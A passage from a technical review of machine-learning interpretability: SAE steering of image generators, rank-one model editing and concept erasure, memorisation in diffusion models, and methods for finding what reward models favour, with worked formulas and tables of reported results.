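| Nitro-1-PixArt | 0.0179 | 0.0199 | 69% | 14 of 15 |
| SANA | 0.0198 | 0.0284 | 82% | 0 of 15 |

Contrastive retrieval gave a larger gain for every SAE in every setting, but it did not consistently preserve the rest of the image. On SANA, it changed the rest of the image more for all 15 SAEs. A mask limits where the vector is added, but attention in later layers can carry its effect to other positions. Xu and colleagues suggest that the patches that activate a feature show what it responds to, while the spread of an edit depends on what the feature's decoder vector adds to the activations.

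The strength $\rho$ also affects this spread. In one of the paper's examples, raising $\rho$ from 0.15 to 0.30 nearly doubled the change outside the region, with no further gain inside it.

These gains are biased upward because Xu and colleagues chose the strength that gave the largest gain in each case, then reported that image's score. If an edit had no real effect and each of ten independent scores were equally likely to rise or fall, at least one would rise 99.9% of the time. They also used SigLIP 2 to find the features, choose the strength and measure the result, so an error in its scores could affect all three steps. The comparison between direct and contrastive retrieval is fairer because both had the same advantages. Repeating the sweep with a random direction would show how much of the gain comes from choosing the strength this way.

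A separate experiment on artistic styles did include such a control. Suppressing a style's own feature gave a style-removal score of 53.8% on SANA-Sprint and 44.0% on Nitro-1-PixArt, compared with 3.5% and 1.2% for suppressing the features of other styles.

Prompting is less clearly the best method here than in AxBench. Regenerating the SANA-Sprint images from a prompt that described the edit gave a gain of 0.0379, but it changed the surroundings by a perceptual distance of 0.39, compared with 0.15–0.18 for the contrastive SAE edits. Part of the SAE edits' advantage in preserving the surroundings comes from the mask, which prompting did not use.

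### Editing one word of the prompt

In *SAEdit*, Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) steer an image generator by editing the encoded prompt it receives, without changing the denoising network. They trained an SAE on the output of T5, a text encoder that several image generators share. To find the features for an edit, they compare two prompts, such as "a woman" and "a woman laughing". For each feature, they divide its highest strength in the second prompt by its highest strength in the first. If one feature goes from 2.0 to 2.1 and another from 0.1 to 1.5, the ratios are 1.05 and 15, so they keep the second feature. They repeat this on 100 pairs of prompts and extract the direction that the results share.

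The edit applies only to the token for the person or object to be changed. If $e$ is that token's vector and $d$ is the edit direction,

$$e' = S_{\mathrm{dec}}\big(S_{\mathrm{enc}}(e) + \omega d\big)$$

where $S_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $S_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the SAE's encoder and decoder. Changing the token "woman" but not "kid" makes only the woman laugh. To protect the layout, which forms in the early steps, the strength grows during denoising as $\omega_t = \min(e^{t\omega}-1,\ \tau)$, where this $e$ is the base of natural logarithms and $\tau$ is a cap, set at $15\omega$. With $\omega = 0.2$ and $t$ counting steps from the start, the strength is 0.22 at step 1, 1.72 at step 5 and 3 from step 7 onwards.

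In 390 pairwise comparisons, people preferred SAEdit overall to each of four rival methods in 70–93% of cases. These tests used pictures of people, with edits to attributes such as age and facial expression. The same edits worked on Stable Diffusion 3.5 without retraining because it uses the same text encoder.

D-Scope and SAEdit suit different jobs, and their scores can't be compared because they come from different tests. SAEdit needs no mask and no access to the image network's activations, but it can only target something that has its own word in the prompt. It also depends on how the image network responds to the edited word. Adding a beard to a woman turned her into a man, and making a dog green gave it a cartoon-like texture. Kamenetsky and colleagues suggest that the SAE cannot fully separate concepts that the image model ties together.

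### How steering fails

An average can hide large differences between prompts. If steering raises a trait score by 4 on half of the prompts and by 0 on the others, the average of 2 describes neither group. In Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, Gemma steered with an "alcohol" feature correctly translated "good evening" into French, then added a warning about drinking. Steered with a "China" feature, it answered a question about Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. As with FLUX.1, a feature may also work only on prompts already related to it. A test should therefore keep the steering strength fixed and report how often the intended change occurs, as well as the average.

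The automatic judge can also be wrong. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with a "Spain" feature, Gemma wrote a code comment in Spanish, but the judge scored it zero for concept presence. Reading a sample of outputs is an easy way to find such errors.

Tests that cover only the target trait and general ability can miss side effects of steering, such as changes in safety. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* found signs that trait vectors overlap with refusal. In most runs the overlap made the models safer, but for sycophancy in Llama it did not.

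When features detect a concept without producing it, a different remedy is to choose features by their effect on the output. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) automates this choice by training a separate selector to pick one SAE feature to amplify at each token, with a reward for success on the task. The method logs each choice, so the team can locate tokens where amplifying a different feature would have changed whether the answer was correct. The selector improved Gemma-2-2B's accuracy in tests that included mathematics and refusal. Higher accuracy alone does not show that a feature works for the reason its label suggests, so the labels still need separate tests.

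Work on image classifiers suggests that selecting features matters there too, though less than the largest gain implies. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) improved a classifier's accuracy by up to 4.1 percentage points by amplifying all of an image's active SAE features equally. When they used similar images and their true labels to select features, the best gain rose to 21.4 points. But steering with those labels and no SAE gained 20.2 points on the same dataset and model, so most of the improvement came from the labels. The team also found it useful to switch steering off for any input that the SAE reconstructs badly.

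## Editing a rule or erasing a concept permanently

Steering lasts only as long as someone keeps changing the model's activations. If a developer releases the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without steering, so a permanent change has to be made in the weights themselves. Editing replaces one rule or fact with another. Erasure tries to remove everything the model knows about a concept, and it fails if that knowledge can be recovered.

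### A layer as a memory

*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu et al., 2020) treats one layer of a GAN as a memory that maps keys to values. A key $k$ is the vector that reaches the layer at one location in the image. Similar places, such as the tops of towers, have similar keys in different images. The layer's weights $W$ turn each key into a value $v = Wk$, which later layers turn into visible shapes. Giving the key for tower tops a new value therefore changes every tower the generator draws.

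The new value should disturb the others as little as possible. Suppose the layer stores pairs $(k_i, v_i)$, and its weights $W$ minimise the total squared error $\sum_i\|v_i - Wk_i\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$WC = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top, \qquad C = \sum_i k_i k_i^\top$$

The matrix $C$ summarises which keys occur and how often. The new weights $W'$ should minimise the same error subject to $W'k = v$. This constraint adds a term with an unknown vector $\Lambda$, so that $W'C = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top + \Lambda k^\top$. Subtracting the first equation gives $W' = W + \Lambda(C^{-1}k)^\top$, and the constraint then fixes $\Lambda$:

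$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

The added matrix has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single vector, $C^{-1}k$.

For example, let $W$ and $C$ both be the 2-by-2 identity matrix, with $k = (1,0)$ and $v = (0,1)$. The new matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It maps (1, 0) to (0, 1) as intended, and it still maps (0, 1) to itself. But the mixed key (0.6, 0.8), which used to map to itself, now maps to (0, 1.4) because it overlaps with the edited key. In general, another key $q$ receives the fraction $k^\top C^{-1}q \,/\, k^\top C^{-1}k$ of the change. For the mixed key, this fraction is 0.6.

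$C$ reduces this damage for common keys. If the layer also stores the mixed key nine times, the fraction of the change that key receives falls from 0.6 to 0.09. But the rarer key (0, 1) now receives −0.64 of the change instead of none, so an edit that looks harmless on average can still damage rare keys.

Real layers contain nonlinear steps, so Bau and colleagues take the direction $C^{-1}k$ from the formula and find $\Lambda$ by gradient descent. In their interface, a user copies an object from one generated image, pastes it into another and marks a few similar places where the rule should apply. One edit takes about eight seconds on a single GPU.

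### Rewriting an image generator

After a user pasted a hat onto one horse's head and marked the heads of four other horses, a generator put hats on horses in many poses, although its training data contained no horses with hats. Another edit made trees grow from church towers. In a generator of kitchen images, adding windows normally produced reflections on shiny tables. A rank-one change to a single layer reversed this rule, so adding windows dimmed the reflections.

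Bau and colleagues measured two edits, adding smiles to faces and turning church domes into spires, on 10,000 images each. The table gives the perceptual distance between the original and edited images outside the intended region (lower is better). The last column shows how often people judged a method's image more realistic than the low-rank edit's, in 1,000 comparisons per method.

| Method | Smiling faces | Dome pixels changed correctly | Change elsewhere (faces, churches) | Judged more realistic (faces, churches) |
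|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank edit of one layer | 84% | 92% | 0.04, 0.02 | – |
| Unrestricted edit of one layer | 91% | 81% | 0.30, 0.29 | 7%, 38% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 86% | 41% | 0.40, 0.36 | 9%, 27% |
| No edit | 78% | – | – | 51%, 64% |

Restricting the direction of the edit did the most to protect the rest of the image, but it also made the smile edit weak, since 78% of faces already smiled. People judged the unedited churches more realistic than those edited to have spires in 64% of comparisons.

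The method also removed watermarks that the church generator had learned from stock photographs. Text was visible in the middle of 64 of 1,000 unedited images and at the bottom of 26. Switching off 30 units left text at the bottom of six images, while a rank-one edit left none. The method removed glasses from faces less cleanly, and some images kept the side arms or the distortion from the lenses.

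### From image rules to facts

In 2022 a team that again included David Bau applied the same idea to language models with a method called ROME. In ROME, $W$ is the output matrix of an MLP block. The key represents the subject of a fact, such as "Space Needle", and the new value makes the model complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with a different city. A successor, MEMIT, spreads its changes over several layers and can edit many facts at once.

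The ROME team used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching in which the altered run has noise added to the subject's tokens. In one example, the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. On average, restoring the original activations had the largest effect in early layers, so the team edited those layers.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing predicts edit success for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already produced correctly, and used ROME to overwrite each one at several layers. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, yet editing those layers still worked. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised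 this to 94.8%.

These figures alone could mislead, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, with other goals that included erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

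They suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to do so. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what another contributes. On this view, tracing correctly shows where information passes in a normal run, but not necessarily the best place to intervene. A successful edit at a layer is also poor evidence that the fact was stored there. Their tests used short English prompts about simple facts, and larger models may behave differently.

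### Replies to the localisation result

One reply is that causal tracing locates the wrong stage. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the components that look up an answer from the later ones that extract it. For facts about athletes, it uses probes to find the MLP layers where the athlete's sport first becomes readable and edits those layers, because an edit to the later stage may block one route to the answer while leaving others open. Hase and colleagues' result concerns tracing and a related method that zeroes activations, so it does not rule out this approach.

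Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so checking one attribution method against another would only measure their agreement. *LACUNA* (2026) avoids this by fixing which parameters will store certain knowledge before the model is trained on the data. Researchers can then measure whether a method finds those parameters, though success on planted knowledge might not carry over to knowledge a model stored by itself.

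The location of an edit may also matter less than how much the target's representation overlaps with others. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied the model while keeping the data and the three unlearning algorithms fixed. With each algorithm, models with less entangled representations forgot the target with less damage to other knowledge. The mixed key in the earlier example shows the same effect on a small scale.

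The components that matter can also change with further training. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) examined localisations made before such training and found that gradient-based methods were better at identifying the components that would matter afterwards. The safest way to choose where to edit the current weights is to try several layers and compare the results on held-out facts.

### Thousands of edits in a row

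To keep a model's facts up to date, developers need to edit it many times. Each new edit can alter earlier ones, by the same fraction that gave the side effect on the mixed key. Edits can also accumulate until the model loses its general abilities, which researchers call model collapse. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) points out that further edits are pointless once a model no longer understands language.

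Barez and colleagues report that ROME and MEMIT had substantial side effects and that newer methods, such as AlphaEdit and CrispEdit, have largely reduced them. AlphaEdit restricts each change to directions that a set of protected keys does not use, so the values for those keys stay the same. This requires unused directions. In the two-dimensional example, protecting both (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) would leave none, so no edit would be possible.

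Recent papers explain collapse differently. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) link a model's general abilities to the dominant singular directions of its weight matrices, those along which a matrix stretches its input most. Repeated edits disrupt these directions, and performance falls at the same time. Their method, REVIVE, protects the directions, and they report that it preserves much of the model's general ability in tests of up to 20,000 edits.

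*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) found that several stable editors share a normalisation step, and that removing it causes immediate collapse. The step makes successive changes nearly perpendicular and limits their size. Direction matters because 10,000 edits of length 0.01 add up to a change of length 100 if they all point the same way, but only 1 if they are all perpendicular to each other.

Interpretability tools may also help. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse transcoders to find a circuit for each fact and edits only the features in that circuit. After 3,000 edits, its models kept their scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, while models edited with the other methods in the study deteriorated.

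Long sequences of edits remain an unsolved problem. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tested how well edited models follow instructions that use the new facts. Its method outperformed its rivals on Llama-3.1-8B for up to 20 edits, with an overall score of 67.3%, but its score fell to 59.2% at 40 edits. A model can still score well on standard benchmarks after thousands of edits and yet use the edited facts poorly. Each of these results comes from the team that proposed the method, and their tests differ too much to rank the methods.

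### Erasing a concept from a language model

A concept such as uranium appears in too many facts to edit one at a time. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduces PISCES, a method that instead removes the concept's features from the weights. The output of an MLP block is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, the rows of its output matrix. PISCES uses an SAE to split each of these vectors into features.

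To find a concept's features, PISCES computes which words each feature makes more or less likely, and a person checks the candidates. PISCES then selects the MLP vectors in which a feature's strength is at least a fraction $\tau$ of its maximum $\hat m$ over all vectors, and sets that strength to $-\mu\hat m$. Suppose a golf feature has a maximum strength of 5. With $\tau = 0.5$ and $\mu = 1$, the threshold is 2.5, so PISCES changes a strength of 4 to −5 and leaves a strength of 2 unchanged. Editing fewer vectors limits the damage from the SAE's reconstruction errors.

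Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested eleven concepts, including Harry Potter and guns, on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They asked 50 open questions about each concept and other questions about similar topics. They then fine-tuned each edited model on text about the erased concept, leaving out passages that answered the test questions. Scores in the table are percentages of the original model's score, with Gemma first and Llama second.

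| Method | Erased concept | Similar topics | General knowledge | Erased concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16, 25 | 38, 59 | 57, 93 | 52, 101 |
| AlphaEdit | 25, 74 | 40, 77 | 57, 81 | 80, 102 |
| ELM (fine-tuning added weights) | 15, 21 | 54, 71 | 89, 98 | 85, 103 |
| RMU (fine-tuning on internal representations) | 22, 8 | 77, 87 | 92, 99 | 79, 93 |
| PISCES | 14, 8 | 84, 88 | 97, 99 | 52, 65 |

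On Llama, PISCES and RMU performed almost equally well until relearning, which restored 93% of the original accuracy after RMU and 65% after PISCES. This is the best evidence for editing features directly. But the relearning text didn't contain the answers, so a 65% recovery means much of the knowledge was probably still in the weights. A low relearning score can also be hard to interpret, because a damaged model may relearn badly. On Gemma, relearning restored 52% after MEMIT, but MEMIT had also cut the model's general knowledge score by 43%.

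PISCES depends on the SAE having a clear feature for the concept. It did best on golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland, and worse on uranium, where the features were poor. The model also tended to lose more general knowledge when a concept needed more features. The method leaves attention heads unchanged, although they may store some knowledge too.

A later comparison narrows PISCES's lead. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) tested eight concepts and found that open-question accuracy after erasure with PISCES was 6.5% on Gemma and 5.3% on Llama, compared with 8.2% and 4.8% for RMU. CRISP, another erasure method, scored 2.5% and 5.5%. The paper notes that PISCES was designed to stop a model from generating a concept and shows its strength most clearly on open questions. Multiple-choice questions test whether the model can still recognise the right answer.

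### Erasing a concept from an image generator

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained SAEs on the activations of Stable Diffusion across 50 denoising steps. To choose features for a concept $c$, they compare each feature's share of the total activation on images with the concept and on images without it:

$$\mathrm{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i(D_c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(D_c)} - \frac{\mu_i(D_{\neg c})}{\sum_j \mu_j(D_{\neg c})}$$

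Here $\mu_i(D)$ is the feature's average strength on a set of images $D$ at one denoising step. A feature that supplies 10% of the activation on cartoons and 1% on other pictures scores 0.09. Few features score highly. When one of these high-scoring features is unusually active, SAeUron multiplies its strength by a negative number. It leaves the other features unchanged.

Cywiński and Deja report state-of-the-art concept removal with little damage to other content on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 50 artistic styles and 20 objects. They also report that the method removes several concepts at once and resists adversarial prompts. They trained the SAEs on prompts that covered the benchmark's styles and objects, so the benchmark is a favourable test.

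SAeUron, however, inserts the SAE between two blocks while the generator runs and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. It therefore has the same weakness as steering, because deleting the SAE brings the concept back.

*SAEmnesia* (2025) argues that SAeUron's unsupervised training can spread one concept over several features, which makes the concept harder to remove. SAEmnesia instead trains the SAE with concept labels. It also warns that erasing a concept only in the text encoder leaves the generator open to attacks on deeper layers.

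### Memorised images are not in one place

An image generator sometimes reproduces a training picture almost exactly, which can breach privacy or copyright. To prevent this, two methods, NeMo and Wanda, look for weights that respond unusually to the picture's caption and set them to zero. *Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the pictures were really gone from the model. Hintersdorf had also led the work on NeMo.

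Their test keeps the pruned model's weights $\theta$ fixed and searches for a different prompt vector $y$ that reproduces the picture:

$$y \leftarrow y - \eta\,\nabla_y \,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y)\|^2$$

This is the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model, where $x_t$ is a noisy version of the memorised picture and $\eta$ is the step size. The experiment ran 50 steps on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows the share of memorised pictures that the model still reproduced closely in at least one of ten attempts.

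| Model | Original caption | Optimised prompt vector |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 98% | – |
| Pruned with NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Pruned with Wanda | 0% | 72% |

The pruned models still contained the memorised pictures. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, the search recovered all of them after NeMo and 53% after Wanda. An optimised vector might in principle carry the picture itself, but the same search almost never reproduced pictures that the model had not memorised, and doing so reliably took over 500 steps.

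Kowalczuk and colleagues then looked for a common location. For one picture, they started searches from 100 random prompt vectors, and every search found a trigger. The triggers were widely scattered, and the activations they produced differed about as much as those for captions of different pictures. Wanda selected different weights for different triggers, and these overlapped by less than 60% in most layers. NeMo's overlap looked higher partly because it selected nothing in three of the seven layers, which counted as perfect agreement.

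This is strong evidence against these two ways of localising a picture, though another method could still find a smaller set of weights. Pruning ten times as many weights with Wanda did remove the pictures, but it badly degraded image quality. Fine-tuning the whole model worked better. The team repeatedly searched for new triggers and trained the model to generate similar but different pictures from them. The optimised search then recovered only 2% of the memorised pictures, and the model's FID improved slightly, from 14.44 to 13.61. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights failed.

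The search requires a copy of the picture, so developers can use it as a test but not to discover unknown training data. It also looks for copies of whole pictures, whereas *TACO* (2026) describes generators that copy only one region and vary the rest. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that such copying is harder to detect and remove.

### A checklist for judging an edit

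1. Test paraphrases. Ask about the edited fact in new wordings, with unrelated text in front, and in both open and multiple-choice form. Hase and colleagues divide the rise in the new answer's probability by the largest possible rise. If it goes from 0.02 to 0.51 on a paraphrase, the score is 0.49/0.98, or 0.5.

2. Test neighbouring concepts. After moving the Space Needle to another city, ask about other Seattle landmarks. After erasing Harry Potter, ask about *The Lord of the Rings*. For images, measure the change outside the edited region. Include rare neighbours, since the rank-one formula protects common keys at their expense.

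3. Test general quality. For a language model, compare general knowledge, instruction-following and fluency with the original model's. For an image generator, compare FID and ask people which images look more realistic. In a long series of edits, repeat these tests at intervals and go back to the earliest edits to see whether they still hold.

4. Test persistence. Fine-tune the edited model on related text that does not contain the answers, then repeat the original questions. For an image generator, search for prompt vectors that bring the content back, and run the same search on content the model never learned as a control. Report the model's general quality beside the result, because a badly damaged model can pass this test too.

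## Finding what a scorer rewards without opening it

A generator's behaviour also depends on the scorer used to train it. Anyone who can run the scorer can study what it rewards from the scores alone, by carefully choosing which answers to compare.

### Scoring every one-word answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced exhaustive token search, which scores every token in a reward model's vocabulary as the answer to a question and ranks the results. The question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies are small enough to search in full, with about 128,000 tokens in models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 in those built on Google's Gemma 2. The team tested ten open reward models that ranked high on RewardBench, a public leaderboard. They also tried reading preferences from the probabilities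 of fine-tuned generators, but common words such as "The" and "A" dominated the results.

Two of the reward models came from the same developer, one built on Gemma and one on Llama. The Gemma model scored "LOVE" highest, at 4.56. The Llama model scored "freedom" highest, at 3.36, but scored "LOVE" almost as high, at 3.25. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap of 0.11 predicts that a labeller would prefer "freedom" 53% of the time.

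The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to words for minority groups, and the Llama model ranked "homosexuals" second from last. A search for short answers on the Gemma model found "Jews" among the lowest-scoring answers to both "the greatest thing ever" and "the worst thing ever", which suggests that the model penalises the word itself, not just its oddness as an answer to one question.

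The team also compared the reward models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 people had voted on which of two things they rank higher. Among roughly 7,500 entries, "Black people" came about 203rd in the human ranking and 6,591st on average in the models'. The voters were not a representative sample, but the difference is very large. Christian and colleagues suggest that identity terms appear too often in the rejected answers of safety training data, so reward models learn to score them low. Developers document their training data too poorly for outsiders to check this.

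Common words also tended to score higher. After adjusting for whether words were positive or negative, the team still found this in five of the ten models for "the greatest thing ever" and in eight for "the worst thing ever". This may be because reward models start as copies of language models and keep some of their bias toward frequent words.

### Values inherited from the base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the 2025 data, the choice of base model, considered on its own, accounted for 27% of the variance in token-rank differences between reward models. When the 2025 analysis also included developer, size and RewardBench position, RewardBench position accounted for most of the explained variance. The three highest-ranked models on RewardBench were all 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, so ten models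 are too few to separate these influences.

The follow-up used the same ten models with 54 prompts, half asking about the best thing and half about the worst. The team used word lists that psychologists had validated, instead of picking out striking words by eye. One list has 263 words for agency (achieving individual goals, as in "success") or communion (forming and keeping relationships, as in "friends"). The other has 2,040 words for five moral concepts, such as care and authority.

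On the positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). However, even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words in their top ten, 3.67 against 2.33 on average.

The pattern reversed on the negative prompts, as expected if the difference concerns values. It would have stayed the same if Llama-based models simply scored agency words higher in any answer. The patterns for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity did not reverse, so those results may reflect higher scores for certain words regardless of the prompt, more than a difference in values.

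The same split appeared in the base models, before any reward-model training. The team compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns. Llama ranked the agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked the communion nouns higher, in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

To test whether preference data removes the gap, the team trained its own pairs of reward models on these two base models, using identical data and settings within each pair. One pair was trained on 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, and four others on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from the Unified Feedback dataset. In the Skywork pair, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 steps and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, without closing.

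Changing the data source made little difference, but more data narrowed the gap, and it took about 100,000 comparisons to mitigate it. Even that many did not close the gap between reward models built on Qwen, a third model family, and those built on Llama or Gemma. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team's method deliberately preserved the base model's ability to write text. These controlled runs are better evidence of inheritance than the survey of published models, because both models in each pair were trained on the same preference data.

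### The difference between two models as a reward

The log-ratio that DPO uses to recover a reward from a tuned policy also works for two separately trained models. For any models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the implicit reward that would turn the first into the second is $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log(\pi_2/\pi_1)$, up to a constant for each prompt. A researcher can therefore compute the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama and rank every token by it.

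The raw ratio has a practical problem. Tokens that neither model would ever produce have tiny probabilities, and the ratio of two tiny numbers can be enormous. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. If $p$ is the token's probability under the first model and $q$ its probability under the second, the mixture-weighted log-ratio is

$$\mathrm{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

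The table shows the effect on invented probabilities.

| Token | $p$ (Gemma) | $q$ (Llama) | Log-ratio | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.08 | 0.47 |
| "Love" | 0.50 | 0.10 | −1.61 | −0.48 |
| Code fragment | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁸ | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |

The raw ratio ranks the code fragment first, although no user would ever see it, while the weighted score ranks "Freedom" first. With weighting, the score measures which differences would show up in the models' answers and is no longer a reward in the strict sense.

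To check the score, the team fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to favour ten words about authority. Of the several formulas they tested, the weighted log-ratio best recovered those words. When applied to the original Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, it ranked "Freedom" first and "Love" second from last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to grow with model size. The pairings reuse the same few models, so they provide far fewer than 21 independent tests.

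### From one word to a long answer

Scores on fragments can be erratic, as the "I love to walk" example showed, so a higher score for "freedom" than for "love" as single words may not carry over to paragraphs.

In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues used greedy coordinate gradient, an algorithm from jailbreak research, to search for longer answers that score highly. It starts from any string and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the gradient to find swaps that should raise the score. Unlike exhaustive search, it needs the model's weights and may miss the best answer. On the small Gemma reward model, the highest-scoring answers to "What is the best thing ever?" praised love or called the question subjective, often in broken grammar. The lowest-scoring were strings of code. These results match the one-word findings, but the team did not formally test whether its other results, such as the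 effects of framing, hold for longer answers.

One-word search is therefore a good way to compare scorers on direct questions about values and to find words that a scorer penalises. Its results are weak evidence about how a scorer will rate a page of tax advice, where accuracy, structure and length also matter. A researcher who wants to predict those ratings has to start from real answers and change them.

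### Changing one thing in an answer

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) starts from two answers to the same prompt, one of which the reward model scores higher. A language model finds the words in an answer that relate to one attribute, such as helpfulness, then rewrites the answer around those words to make the higher-scoring answer worse or the lower-scoring one better. A rewrite that reverses the ranking is called a counterfactual, and one that leaves it unchanged is called a semifactual.

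Suppose a student asks for exam advice, and a scorer gives two answers 2.0 and 1.2. Making the first answer vague lowers its score to 1.5. The scorer still prefers it, so this rewrite is a semifactual. Making the original first answer recommend cheating lowers its score to 0.4, which reverses the preference, so this rewrite is a counterfactual. An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of rewrites changing that attribute that reverse the preference, measured over many comparisons.

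The team tested three small reward models with 15 attributes. The method found at least one reversal for each of the two answers in 69% and 80% of comparisons on two sets of short chatbot answers, but in only 33% on HelpSteer2, where the answers are longer and one is clearly better. Two simpler rewriting methods reached at most 26% on any dataset. To check the flip rates, the team looked at harmlessness prompts. The only model trained on harmlessness data was the most distinctive on these prompts, and it reacted most to attributes such as harmlessness and sensitivity.

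The method also exposed faults. This model correctly preferred a refusal to discuss betting on dog fights, but its score for the refusal rose when a rewrite insulted the user or added false information. Two larger reward models, with 8 billion parameters, also preferred disrespectful rewrites.

A flip rate depends on how far apart the answers' original scores were. If the gap is 5 points, an attribute worth 3 points never reverses the preference, and if the gap is 0.1, almost any change does. It is safer to report the change in score as well.

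### Choosing the attributes

Jiang and colleagues took their 15 attributes from earlier work and from language models' suggestions, and they advise adapting the list to the data. Simple counts are enough for formatting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, length in characters, and the share of the answer's words that repeat the question.

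Testing for a suspected fault may require a template designed for it. To measure sycophancy, *One Bias After Another* (2026) adds "I think the answer is" and a suggested answer to a question, then compares two replies that are identical except that one agrees with the user. The test counts how often a reward model switches from the right answer to a wrong one the user suggests. One 8-billion-parameter model switched on 12% of questions in one dataset and 51% in another, so a result from a single topic can be misleading.

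A fixed list can also miss a preference that nobody suspected. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring answer and propose specific behaviours that might explain the difference. They tested each proposal by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. For one reward model, both edits changed the score as predicted for 48% of the proposals from their best version, compared with 21% of the attributes chosen from Jiang and colleagues' list. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, independently of the other, the rate would be 25%.

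For another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, they identified six possible biases from only 50 pairs of answers. The model appeared to reward padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details, mentioning neighbouring topics, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. One example rewrite changes "can" to "should" in "You can expect around 70% accuracy". Whether such a preference is a fault depends on the answer. A statement of uncertainty is useful if the evidence supports it, but their example adds a confidence of 80–90% that has no basis in the prompt.

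The list should include some attributes that ought to affect the score, such as correctness. If bold text raises a score more than correcting an error does, the scorer has a clear fault.

### A small protocol

Suppose a developer suspects that a reward model favours an assertive tone. The developer collects 200 ordinary prompts on varied topics, takes one answer to each, and has a language model rewrite that answer assertively without changing the facts. A person checks a sample of the rewrites.

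Comparing only the original and the rewrite would be misleading, because a rewriting model may also fix typos or add its own style. *RATE* (2024) deals with this by using rewrites of rewrites. Here, the language model turns each assertive answer back to its original tone, so that both versions in the comparison have been through the rewriting process. A fourth version controls for length by padding the original with words that add no information until it is as long as the assertive one. These average scores are invented:

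| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 |
| Original, padded | 1.1 |
| Assertive | 1.6 |
| Assertive, turned back | 1.2 |

The simple comparison gives an effect of 0.6. Comparing the assertive version with the one changed back reduces it to 0.4. If the version changed back is about as long as the original, the assertive version's extra length accounts for 0.1 of that, which leaves 0.3 for tone. This assumes that the effects of tone and length add.

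The padding must add no information, because longer answers sometimes deserve a higher reward. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), part of the link between length and reward reflects real content, so a correction that removes the whole link also removes credit for useful detail. The paper also cites evidence that a generator trained to exploit only one bias, either length or sycophancy, becomes worse on both. A developer who finds one of these biases should test for the other.

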